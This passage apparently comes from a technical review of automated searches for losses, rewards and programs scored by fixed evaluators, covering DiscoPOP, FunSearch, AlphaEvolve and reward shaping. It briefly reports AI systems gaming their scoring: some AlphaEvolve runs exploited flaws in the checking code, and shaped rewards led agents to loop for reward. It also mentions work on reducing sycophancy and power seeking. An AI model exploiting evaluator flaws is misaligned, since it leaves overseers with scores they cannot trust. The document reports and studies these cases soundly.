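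DBAQL, the loss the search ranked first, fell slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval. Its name stands for "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss", but the code never uses the quantile it calculates. DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues singled it out after the other tests, citing its performance on them and its unconventional properties. PADLL scored higher on MT-Bench and at least as well on AlpacaEval, so DiscoPOP's unusual shape evidently influenced their choice.

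The seven losses' MT-Bench ranking only weakly predicts their AlpacaEval ranking, with a rank correlation of about 0.32 between MT-Bench score and plain win rate. With only seven losses, this is weak evidence either way, particularly since the search had already discarded the clearly bad candidates. KTO, a published loss that the researchers also tested, had the lowest MT-Bench score in the comparison, 7.603, but its AlpacaEval win rate of 12.57% was higher than DPO's.

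One reason is noise in the scores. The table includes two models trained with the DPO loss, one trained by the researchers and the other the official release of the same recipe. Their MT-Bench scores differ by 0.078, while the best discovered loss beats DPO by 0.090. If that 0.078 gap is typical of two runs with the same loss, scores have a standard deviation of about 0.055, and the best of ten losses exactly as good as DPO would on average score about 0.085 above DPO's true level. This estimate is rough because it uses only one pair of models, and the official model may differ in some details of training. Still, luck could account for most of the lead on MT-Bench.

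The AlpacaEval results need the same caution. DiscoPOP raised the win rate from 11.23% to 13.21%, with a standard error of about one point on each figure. After the length adjustment, the official DPO model is level with DiscoPOP (14.73% against 14.78%). DiscoPOP's lead is clearest when the models are compared with the starting model, where its adjusted win rate was 65.18% and DPO's was 63.34%. The standard errors there are only about 0.3 points, but they don't cover differences between training runs. The official DPO model got 59.88%, so two models trained with the DPO loss differ by nearly twice DiscoPOP's lead.

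On summarisation, DiscoPOP was slightly behind DPO in three of the four comparisons and ahead only in the length-adjusted comparison with the starting model, 55.10% to 54.64%. Hugging Face now offers DiscoPOP as an optional loss and keeps DPO as the default. The published scores don't support its manual's claim that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on summarisation as well.

All three tests use questions that the search had not used, but the judge is always a version of GPT-4. If GPT-4 rates answers higher for a feature that doesn't make them better, a loss that encourages that feature can score higher on all three tests. The researchers also used the results to choose DiscoPOP from the seven losses, so the tests were not strictly held out for that choice.

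The remaining test did not use GPT-4. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. They repeated the training with different values of β and plotted the classifier's score against how far the model had moved from its reference copy. At β of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP scored higher than DPO while moving the model less. At 0.05 and 0.1, its advantage over the wider set of losses was slight. This is the best evidence that DiscoPOP's advantage is not just a result of using GPT-4 as the judge, though it comes from a much smaller model and a very simple task.

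### What happened at other values of β

The sentiment test also showed that training with DiscoPOP failed when β was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more. The search could not have found this weakness because it trained every candidate with β at 0.05, which Lu and colleagues think is the likely cause of the failure.

The researchers had noticed part of the problem in GPT-4's code. In DPO, β multiplies ρ before any other operation, so changing β stretches the curve without altering its shape. Five of the seven discovered losses, including DiscoPOP, used the raw ρ in at least one place, and PFL left out β altogether. The evaluator could not penalise this because β was fixed at 0.05. For the sentiment test, they rewrote the losses to use βρ/τ in place of the raw ρ. This is where τ comes from, and why it equals the β used in the search.

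After the rewrite, the dip and the hump sit at fixed values of βρ, so their width in ρ is inversely proportional to β. At β = 0.05, the loss pushes the wrong way for ρ between −2.37 and 1.44. At β = 0.01, that range is five times as wide, from about −11.9 to 7.2, so a model has to move much further to get out. In the run with β = 0.01, the model kept writing mostly negative reviews, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it was stuck in the dip.

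At a β of 2.5, this stretch of the curve is very narrow but fifty times steeper than at 0.05. The loss spiked, training collapsed and the model's outputs stopped being valid numbers. Lu and colleagues blame the steepness and suggest limiting the size of each update. Another weakness in the formula could add to the problem. When βρ falls below about −89, the exponential becomes too large for the usual number formats while its weight rounds to zero, so their product is not a valid number. This happens at a ρ of about −36 when β is 2.5, compared with about −1,800 when β is 0.05.

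Training each candidate at two or three values of β could have revealed these failures, but would have taken two or three times the compute. The judge would not have needed to change, because the evaluation was missing a test case.

### Searching for losses with a coded evaluator

Lu and colleagues began with sorting the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set into ten categories, a task where success can be measured exactly and with little computation. GPT-4 wrote each loss, a small image network trained with it for five passes through the data, and the network's accuracy on validation images was the loss's fitness score. GPT-4 first proposed a label-smoothed version of the usual loss, then tuned it, switched to a variant of squared error, and combined the two, which raised accuracy further. The three best losses also worked on other network designs and in runs of 100 passes. When the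 researchers withheld the scores from GPT-4, it did worse and stopped refining its ideas.

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, wanted a similarly clear measure for preference losses. They argue that comparing such losses on language models is expensive and noisy, and that it is hard to judge whether one response is better than another. They therefore compared the losses in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In their main task, a simulated four-legged "ant" that can already walk has to learn to walk without using one leg. The training data are pairs of recorded walks, ranked by the simulator's true reward. The same reward then scores the trained agent, so the evaluator is ordinary code.

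Small neural networks represented these losses, so no language model wrote them. An evolutionary method adjusted the networks by training 256 agents at each step. The search helped most when the data contained errors. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, an agent trained with the best discovered loss reached a reward of 3,417, compared with 2,049 for the best hand-designed method and 1,519 for DPO.

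Alfano and colleagues then used the discovered losses on language models. Some were close copies of a published method, CPO, and performed like it, but the more original ones did poorly. These losses, discovered in the simulator, keep widening the gap between the two answers long after the preferred one is ahead. Alfano and colleagues think this works when the recorded data cover most situations, as the walks did, and leads to over-optimisation when they don't. The losses had also been used on only a narrow range of probabilities, and their shape was irregular outside it.

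The researchers had more success with a loss they designed by hand, using what they learned in the simulator. It begins as plain imitation and gradually shifts to learning from preferences. On AlpacaEval it had the highest raw win rate in all three combinations of model and data, for example 35.4% against 30.7% for DPO, but DPO was ahead in one of the three after adjustment for length. The judge was again a language model, this time Llama 3.1. The simulator gave the researchers a clean evaluator for the search, but it measured how well simulated ants walked, so people had to decide which findings would carry over to chat.

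A more recent search avoids the transfer by staying with a problem that code can score. In the work of Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPref*, a language model writes preference losses for networks that plan delivery routes and factory schedules. A network proposes many solutions to one problem, the cheaper of any two counts as preferred, and the network trains on those pairs. Each candidate c gets the score

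F(c) = ½ × [(J_ref − J_c) early + (J_ref − J_c) late]

where J_c is the cost of the solutions after a short training run with the candidate, and J_ref is the cost after an identical run with a published loss. "Early" runs start from an untrained network and "late" ones from a partly trained network, so a loss that helps only at the beginning gets less credit.

The language model first writes a program that computes the loss for a single pair, with all pairs counting equally. The search then freezes that program and looks for a second one that sets how much each pair counts. Gu and colleagues accept that searching in two stages can miss good combinations, but it lets them tell which program changed the score. For each of four types of problem, they searched at one problem size, then trained networks from scratch with the resulting losses. These losses beat the best hand-designed preference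 loss at every size they tried, including sizes not used in the search.

AutoPref also checks each candidate's behaviour before any training. Adding a constant to all costs or multiplying them by a positive number must leave the loss almost unchanged, which guards against the kind of scale dependence DiscoPOP had with β. Another check swaps the preferred and rejected solutions and requires the loss to push each one in the opposite direction from before. DiscoPOP's formula would fail this check when |ρ| is between 1.44 and 2.37, because it pushes the same answer up in both orders, so a search with this check would have rejected DiscoPOP before any evaluator scored it.

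## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: programs scored by user-written code

FunSearch's evaluator for sets of vectors is deterministic, so anyone can repeat its check and get the same score without trusting the language model or the search. DiscoPOP's judge, by contrast, gave noticeably different scores to two models trained with the same loss.

### Cap sets

The vectors are lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Adding three vectors means adding the digits in each position and keeping the remainder after dividing by 3. A cap set is a collection in which no three different vectors add up to all zeros. For n = 2, the vectors 11, 12, 21 and 22 form a cap set, and no larger one exists. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 vectors to choose from, too many to try every combination.

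The user gives FunSearch a short Python program with three parts:

- The evaluator takes a finished set and returns its size if it is a cap set, or nothing if it isn't.
- The skeleton builds the set greedily. It sorts all the vectors by priority, then goes down the list and adds each one that doesn't complete a forbidden triple.
- The priority function takes one vector and returns a number. Only this part changes during the search.

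The initial priority function returns 0 for every vector. If the vectors are in counting order, the skeleton keeps every vector that uses only two of the three digits, which gives 256 vectors for n = 8. The skeleton can't build an invalid set, so the search only has to find a better order.

Codey, a Google model trained on code, proposed the programs. Each prompt contained two earlier priority functions, the lower-scoring one first, and the opening line of a third for Codey to complete. The search used about a million completions. It kept several separate populations of programs and periodically restarted the worst half of these populations with copies of good programs from the others, to avoid converging on one idea too early.

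Using FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues found a cap set of 512 vectors for n = 8, beating the previous record of 496, and matched the best known sizes for n = 3 to 7. The winning function adjusts a vector's priority according to whether the same digit appears in mirrored positions. The researchers simplified it by hand into an explicit construction with four groups of 128 vectors each. The result is easy to check because each of the 130,816 pairs in the set has exactly one vector that would complete a forbidden triple, and that vector must be absent.

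### The capacity bound

Mathematicians are more interested in how fast the maximum size grows with the dimension n. It grows roughly like Cⁿ, where C is called the capacity, and the best proven upper bound on C is 2.756. A cap set of size c in n dimensions proves that C is at least c^(1/n). The 512 vectors therefore give a lower bound of only 2.181, below the 2.2180 already known. The stronger bounds come from "admissible sets", which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. FunSearch can build admissible sets with the same kind of skeleton and priority function.

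| Lower bound on C | Source |
|---|---|
| 2.2180 | Previous record (2022) |
| 2.2184 | FunSearch, unrestricted search |
| 2.2194 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only, 15 dimensions |
| 2.2202 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only, 24 dimensions |

Researchers contributed to the improvement between the second and third rows. They read the program behind the 2.2184 result and saw that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within a group left the set unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space that let them reach higher dimensions.

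Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, attributes this observation to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, one of FunSearch's developers, and gives him 99.99% of the credit for the exchange. That seems to give the search too little credit, since it produced the symmetric program, but 0.0018 of the total gain of 0.0022 came after the human change.

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, also argues that Codey shows very little mathematical understanding. It sees two functions and writes a third without being told what problem they belong to, so even a brilliant mathematician in its place would have no chance to use what they know. This may be slightly too strong, because the published starting function has a one-line description that mentions the cap set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also think the model uses little context, and they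 describe it as a source of varied programs that occasionally contain interesting ideas.

Codey still did far better than random editing. Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run on an admissible-set problem. The starting function was 1,161 points below the maximum. After 840 calls to the model the gap was 468, after 88,548 calls it was 75, and after 1,732,100 calls the search reached the maximum. When the developers replaced the model with hand-written code that made random edits, the search needed more than a million variants to get within 800 points of the maximum. The run also shows why a graded score matters, because an evaluator that only checked whether a set was the maximum size would have returned the same result for the first 1.7 million calls.

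### Bin packing and the three conditions

FunSearch's second main problem was online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. The candidate program scores every bin that has room, and the item goes into the one with the highest score. The evaluator checks that the packing is valid and returns the negative of the average number of bins used across many instances.

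The usual rules are first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with room for it, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin that still has room for it. The table shows how many extra bins each rule needs, as a percentage of a lower bound on the number needed when all the items are known in advance. OR1 and OR4 are public benchmarks, and the other two columns use items drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems.

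| Rule | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42 | 5.23 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Best fit | 5.81 | 4.94 | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| FunSearch | 5.30 | 2.47 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

For the OR benchmarks, the search used generated instances the size of OR1. OR4 is therefore a held-out evaluation with larger problems, and the advantage grew there. Best fit tends to leave small gaps that no later item can fill. Several of the discovered rules instead choose the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly, and otherwise place it where it leaves a larger, more useful space.

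These are average results for particular kinds of instance. Other packing rules have strong worst-case guarantees, which this evaluator doesn't measure. Davis couldn't establish whether first fit and best fit were the strongest rules to compare against.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions under which FunSearch works best:

1. An efficient evaluator is available.
2. The score is "rich", meaning that it shows how much a candidate has improved instead of only whether it passes.
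3. The user can supply a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve.

Proving theorems fails the second condition because it is unclear how to score a partly successful proof. Satisfying as many logical clauses as possible meets it, since the number of satisfied clauses is a score. Davis would change "works best" to "works at all". He adds that the skeleton must be able to reach a good solution, which the user can rarely know beforehand.

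### What AlphaEvolve changed

FunSearch evolves one function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines across a whole file. AlphaEvolve also needs thousands of model calls instead of millions, which leaves more computing time for each candidate. FunSearch's evaluations had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, but Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate each candidate, spread over many machines.

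The AlphaEvolve paper describes the human as defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve as figuring out "How?". The human's part includes an initial program and a function h, which takes a solution and returns one or more numbers for the search to maximise. AlphaEvolve tests candidates in stages to limit the computation spent on weak ones.

Scoring programs on several measures can help even if the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different measures also tend to work differently, which gives the language model more varied examples. The user still chooses all the measures, including any grades from a language model.

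AlphaEvolve's prompts can include explanations, equations and research papers, so Davis's point about missing context doesn't apply to it. In tests on matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve did worse when this context was removed or when it used only a small language model.

Google used AlphaEvolve on several of its own systems:

| Task | What the search measured | Further checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
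| Assigning jobs to data-centre machines | Performance in a simulator with past workloads | Newer workloads, then live use | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources on average |
| Splitting up matrix products for Gemini's training | Running time on real chips | Input sizes not used in the search | 23% faster on average; training time down 1% |
| FlashAttention, a core step in language models | Running time, with outputs compared on random inputs | Experts confirmed it for all inputs | 32% faster |
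| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Area and power | Formal checks and the chip's designers | Removed unnecessary bits |

The job scheduler solves a problem related to online bin packing, with processor time and memory as the two dimensions. Its live results are the strongest evidence in the table because they don't depend on the simulator. The circuit result is the weakest because other design tools found the same saving independently.

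Novikov and colleagues call the automated metric a key advantage but "also a limitation", since it rules out work that needs manual experiments.

### 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The search is also an example of objective discovery because it changed a loss, among other things.

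A multiplication scheme of this type corresponds to splitting a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, each of which requires one multiplication. The initial program used gradient descent to find the pieces, with a loss that measured how far their sum was from the table. AlphaEvolve rewrote the optimiser, the starting values and the loss. The new loss adds a term that pulls entries towards whole or half numbers and another that penalises large values.

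The evaluator runs the program from many random starts, rounds the entries, and reports the smallest number of multiplications found and the share of starts that reached it. It measures neither of the extra loss terms. AlphaEvolve kept them because they helped produce smaller exact schemes. The whole-number term did not come entirely from the language model, because the researchers' prompt asked for nearly whole-number solutions. AlphaEvolve did worse when it could change only the loss than when it could change the whole file.

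The search lowered the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods for 4 × 4 matrices already used fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) doubts that the 48-step method has much practical value, because it uses complex multiplications even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Each complex multiplication takes three real ones, so for real matrices the method needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications.

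Repeating the method on larger matrices lowers the growth rate from about n^2.807 to n^2.792. But if every multiplication is complex, real matrices would need around 10³² rows before the new method used fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Davis's objection therefore holds for real matrices, but for complex 4×4 matrices the new method uses 48 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49.

### The wider record in mathematics

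Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One problem was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

Davis found the range of problems impressive but was unsure how much the results mattered. The proven upper limit for the sphere problem is 868, so one extra sphere closes 0.36% of the gap. He also complained that the developers had published only the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record and had said little about the human effort and computing time involved. (Another of his doubts was mistaken. He saw no sign that AlphaEvolve had worked in any language but Python, but the circuit in the table above was written in Verilog, a hardware language.)

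*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, addressed much of the complaint about missing results. Its four researchers, one of whom is the mathematician Terence Tao, describe experiments on 67 problems, including ones they tried only briefly and ones where AlphaEvolve fell short of published results. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of the problems and improved on it in several.

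Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. For one simple problem, many runs with a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars in model fees. On a harder problem, the same model couldn't produce the most elaborate constructions.

For mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve mostly evolved search programs instead of the mathematical objects themselves. Each program got a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and its score was the quality of the object it ended with. One slow call to the language model could start a fast search through millions of possibilities. Programs that made large, rough improvements tended to score highest early on, while those that made fine adjustments tended to score highest later.

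In another mode, a candidate had to solve a problem for every size at once. One such problem concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The space is a finite grid whose coordinates are the remainders after division by a prime p, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. The evaluator averaged the normalised size over many primes. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

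p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The first two terms were already known, so the improvement is in the smaller remaining part. An evaluator can test a construction on many primes but not on all of them, so the general claim needed a proof. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote one, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

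On a related problem, about Nikodym sets, a hint improved AlphaEvolve's results without any change to the evaluator. In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions well short of the best known size, although the evaluator could have identified a better one. The researchers ran it again with a hint that gave the achievable size but not how to reach it. The results improved immediately and eventually matched the best known size to leading order.

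Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve did best when the score changed smoothly, so that small improvements were visible. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, counting the touching cylinders would have given the search little guidance, and a score based on distances worked better. They also report that some runs exploited flaws in the checking code.

The method also produces examples, which can show that an object of a certain size exists but not that a better one is impossible. The researchers think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but took too much effort, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. Their assessment supports Davis's view that the range of suitable problems is narrow. Davis also expected FunSearch's approach to be one of the least promising uses of AI in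 mathematics, but the number of new results since then counts against that.

Georgiev and colleagues say that further work has already improved on several results in the AlphaEvolve white paper, and they expect some of their own results to be improved on too.

Other researchers can now run similar searches. Ellenberg and others built a version of FunSearch that mathematicians could use in practice, which Davis says took serious work. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, appeared within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement, and ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve followed.

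### When the program is a learning rule

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, AlphaEvolve rewrote learning algorithms that play games with hidden information, such as poker. One family of methods, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), plays a game against itself many times. After each round it computes a "regret" for every action, which measures how much better that action would have done, and then chooses actions with high regret more often. Its final strategy is an average of its strategies over the rounds.

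AlphaEvolve could rewrite how CFR accumulates regret, turns it into a strategy and averages the strategies. The evaluator was minus the exploitability of the final strategy, averaged over four small games. Exploitability is

(1/N) × Σ [best payoff player i could get by switching strategy − payoff player i gets now]

where the sum covers all N players. It is zero when nobody can gain by switching. The researchers calculated it exactly by going through the whole game, which removes noise but restricts the method to games with fewer than 350,000 distinct decision situations.

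The winning algorithm, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability of the compared methods on 15 of 18 games. The search had used only four of the 18. The researchers then removed the algorithm's parts one at a time. Without the part that tracks how much regrets fluctuate, exploitability rose about sevenfold on the four training games but only about 7% on the other 14, so that part had mostly adapted to the games in the evaluator.

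The researchers then built a simpler version of VAD-CFR by hand, keeping only the three parts that mattered most. It was about six times as exploitable as VAD-CFR on the training games but about 24% less exploitable on the held-out games. AlphaEvolve would have rejected it and kept VAD-CFR. The researchers used held-out results when deciding which parts to keep, so the 24% may slightly overstate the improvement. They also ran only one search, and another might find different parts.

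One of the retained parts ignores the first 500 rounds when averaging. All the comparisons last 1,000 rounds, so they can't show whether 500 is a good choice for shorter or longer runs. DiscoPOP had a similar problem with β, which its search never varied.

Evaluators for single-agent learning are noisier, because each score requires a new training run. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* trains every candidate update rule in full on a fixed set of environments and uses the combined results to select among them. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) start with short runs to save money. Their system rewrites up to five parts of a standard learning algorithm, including its losses and the way it processes rewards. Fitness is the average return, or total reward, the trained agent earns.

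Every candidate first trains for 50,000 steps with one random seed. Promising ones train for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and five finalists train for a million steps with three. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes 87 GPU-hours for 230 candidates, compared with about 1,330 for training them all in full. This process could eliminate an algorithm that improves slowly but would eventually perform better.

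The evolved programs beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC, a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots, the median gain was 39.8% when the search started from the researchers' own code. On nine of those tasks, the researchers also ran the search from stronger open-source code. The median gain on these nine tasks was only 2.6% from the open-source code, compared with 20.1% from the researchers' own code. On four of the nine, the program evolved from the researchers' code did worse than the unevolved open-source code.

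The size of some gains also depends on luck. On one task, in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it, the average return was 141 times higher than at the start. The three training runs behind that average scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so the evolved algorithm learned the task in only one of them. The system also picks the best of the five finalists by their final scores and appears to report those same scores, which would favour a lucky finalist.

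There is better evidence that some of the changes are useful. In 16 of 17 SAC searches, the winning program replaced the usual squared error in one of its losses with a version that gives less weight to very large errors. The exception was a four-legged robot task, where the search gained only 1.4%. Starting from the stronger code raised the gain on that task to 27.3%, so the first search had missed much higher-scoring code.

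## Which objectives a fixed evaluator can select

All the searches described so far keep or drop candidates based on their scores under F. They can favour qualities that nobody wrote into F, as long as those qualities help to raise the score. If two candidates score the same, the evaluator gives the search no reason to prefer either, so qualities that don't affect the score depend on what the proposer tends to write and on chance.

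### Two gaits with the same speed

Suppose F is the average speed of a simulated humanoid, and the proposer writes three kinds of reward:

| What the reward pays for | Share of the proposer's output | Trained gait | F (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 70% | Low hopping | 6.0 |
| Speed, an upright torso and alternating legs | 10% | Upright running | 6.0 |
| Speed, with a faulty formula | 20% | Falls over | 0.5 |

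A round of 16 almost always includes a reward that trains an agent to reach 6 metres per second, so the search discards faulty rewards. If it breaks ties at random, it picks a hopping agent 87.5% of the time and an upright runner 12.5% of the time. This seven-to-one ratio is the same as in the proposer's output, and drawing 400 candidates instead of 16 does not change it.

More generally, let p(R) be the probability that the proposer writes R. If the samples are independent, the search uses only scores, and F(A(R1)) = F(A(R2)), then

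P(search selects R1) / P(search selects R2) = p(R1) / p(R2)

Someone who wants upright running can ask for it in the prompt, which changes the right-hand side, or add it to F, which breaks the tie.

Exact ties are unusual when F is a measurement like speed. Suppose hopping reaches 6.1 metres per second and running reaches 6.0. If the scores are precise, the search picks hopping whenever both are available, giving up the better gait to gain 0.1 metres per second. (In Eureka's human-feedback study, most people preferred the slower of two gaits.) If scores vary by half a metre per second between training runs, the choice is mostly chance. A lucky win can have a lasting effect, because the proposer then writes variations on the winner.

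There is some evidence that training methods with similar benchmark scores can differ on measures the search did not optimise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), language-model agents searched for training methods that reduce faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Two extra searches accepted only methods that a language-model judge rated as sufficiently novel, and their results on the scored benchmarks matched or beat those of the ordinary searches. On a separate audit that the searches had not optimised, the novel method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy. These differences may be partly luck, because there was only one extra search per fault.

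The proposer also favoured one type of method for some faults. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each fault. On two other faults, however, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it scored higher.

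### How far selection moves the proposer

Selecting the best of several samples changes which candidates the search is likely to return. KL divergence can measure this change, just as it measured how far a model had moved from its reference copy in the DPO derivation.

Let u be the share of the proposer's output that a candidate beats on F. For a single random sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N independent samples it has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence between the two distributions is

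∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is about 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.0 for 400 and 12.8 for a million. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) Ties make the divergence smaller, so the formula gives an upper limit.

Selecting the best of N candidates can make any kind of candidate at most N times as likely as it was in a single attempt. If the proposer writes a certain kind of reward once in 10,000 attempts, the best of 16 attempts will be that kind at most 0.16% of the time, and the best of 400 at most 4% of the time, however good those rewards are.

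Selection with a coarse evaluator changes the proposer's distribution of candidates even less. If F is a pass-or-fail test and half the candidates pass, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.7 nats, because further samples can't improve the choice once one candidate has passed.

The formula applies only when every sample comes from the same distribution. This is true within a round of Eureka, which uses one prompt for all 16 rewards, but the best reward is then included in the next prompt. A reward that GPT-4 would write once in a million attempts from the original prompt might appear once in ten attempts when the prompt already contains a similar one. Five rounds of 16 samples can therefore move the search much further from the original prompt than 80 independent samples could.

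The limits for five rounds add up to about 9.2 nats, but this total compares Eureka with a loop that feeds back a random candidate and its training summary each round. It leaves out the effect of the summary itself, which may show GPT-4 that a penalty stayed at zero throughout training. GPT-4 can therefore use information that F lacks, but the search keeps the resulting change only if F increases.

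### Why the best reward can look unlike F

In the grid world, penalizing thirst raised fitness even though drinking itself added none. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the best reward encouraged something like play. Two boxes contained food, and an agent could eat only in the step after it opened a closed box, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, so no agent could gain fitness in the first 10,000 steps.

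F counted only meals, but the reward function it selected from 54,000 candidates favored opening boxes even when they were empty. This function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent learned to open boxes during the first half of its life, so it could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on eating did not start learning about the boxes until then.

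Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied when such a reward helps. Their agent searched three corridors for a worm, which reappeared in a different corridor each time the agent ate it. The designer's reward function rewarded only eating. The researchers searched for an alternative that could also reward actions the agent had not taken recently, and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan.

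An agent that couldn't plan moved at random under either reward, and one that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible with the designer's reward. Between these extremes, the alternative reward helped a lot. In some cases, an agent using it did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

The gap was larger when the agent could see the worm only by standing on it. With the designer's reward, the agent ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate one every 167. With the best alternative reward, the agent ate one every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of where the worm might be ate one every 9. The best alternative put a weight of 0.989 on trying neglected actions and only 0.147 on eating.

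Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's. If they are right, much of what looks original in a discovered reward makes up for a particular learner's weaknesses, and a better learner would need less of it.

A theorem from 1999 describes another way in which rewards can differ without a difference in purpose. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered adding a shaping term to an existing reward:

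R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and the potential Φ assigns a number to every state. For any Φ, R′ and R have the same best policies.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof for endless runs with γ below 1 and a bounded Φ. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping terms add up to

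[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping shifts every policy's total by the same amount, which preserves their ranking.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how other kinds of shaping can go wrong. A bicycle moves along a line of positions towards a goal. It gets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for each earlier move. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward one position and back again now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, a bicycle that goes back and forth for ever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

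With a potential that rises by 3 per position, the backward move also loses 3, so the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for heading towards the goal but not penalised for heading away, and rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added term makes a worse policy look best in some environment. Jenner and colleagues proved that this holds even when certain moves are known to be impossible, provided that the agent can choose among the remaining next states.

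Many discovered rewards lack this guarantee. Eureka's cabinet reward, for example, gives the agent credit at every step for how far the drawer is open, and the prompt does not require a potential. Hand-written rewards often lack the guarantee too. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics rely on simpler shaping without it. Eureka's evaluator tests only whether a reward works for one learner in one simulator.

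A fixed F can therefore select rewards of many forms, but they all serve the same purpose, since each survives only by raising F. The theorem alone gives infinitely many rewards with the same best policies, and many more help in practice because learners are limited. The existence of equivalent rewards also affects how researchers should measure novelty. Jenner and colleagues give a rule for picking one standard representative from each family of rewards that differ only by a potential. Comparing those representatives would remove some differences that are counted as new under the plain correlations in the Eureka paper.

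### What makes a goal gradable

Since the purpose comes from F, a lot depends on which purposes people can turn into an F. Five properties matter most:

- A score has to be cheap. Eureka needs about 400 per task and FunSearch about a million, and no panel of experts could supply that many.
- It has to arrive soon. If the effect of a school reading programme takes five years to show, a search can complete only two rounds in ten years, even if each test costs almost nothing.
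- It should vary little when the same candidate is tested again. Averaging over several runs reduces noise but makes each score more expensive.
- It should separate bad candidates from slightly less bad ones, which FunSearch's developers call a rich score.
- It has to be valid, so that a high score means the candidate does what the evaluator's author wanted. Repeating a measurement doesn't improve this.

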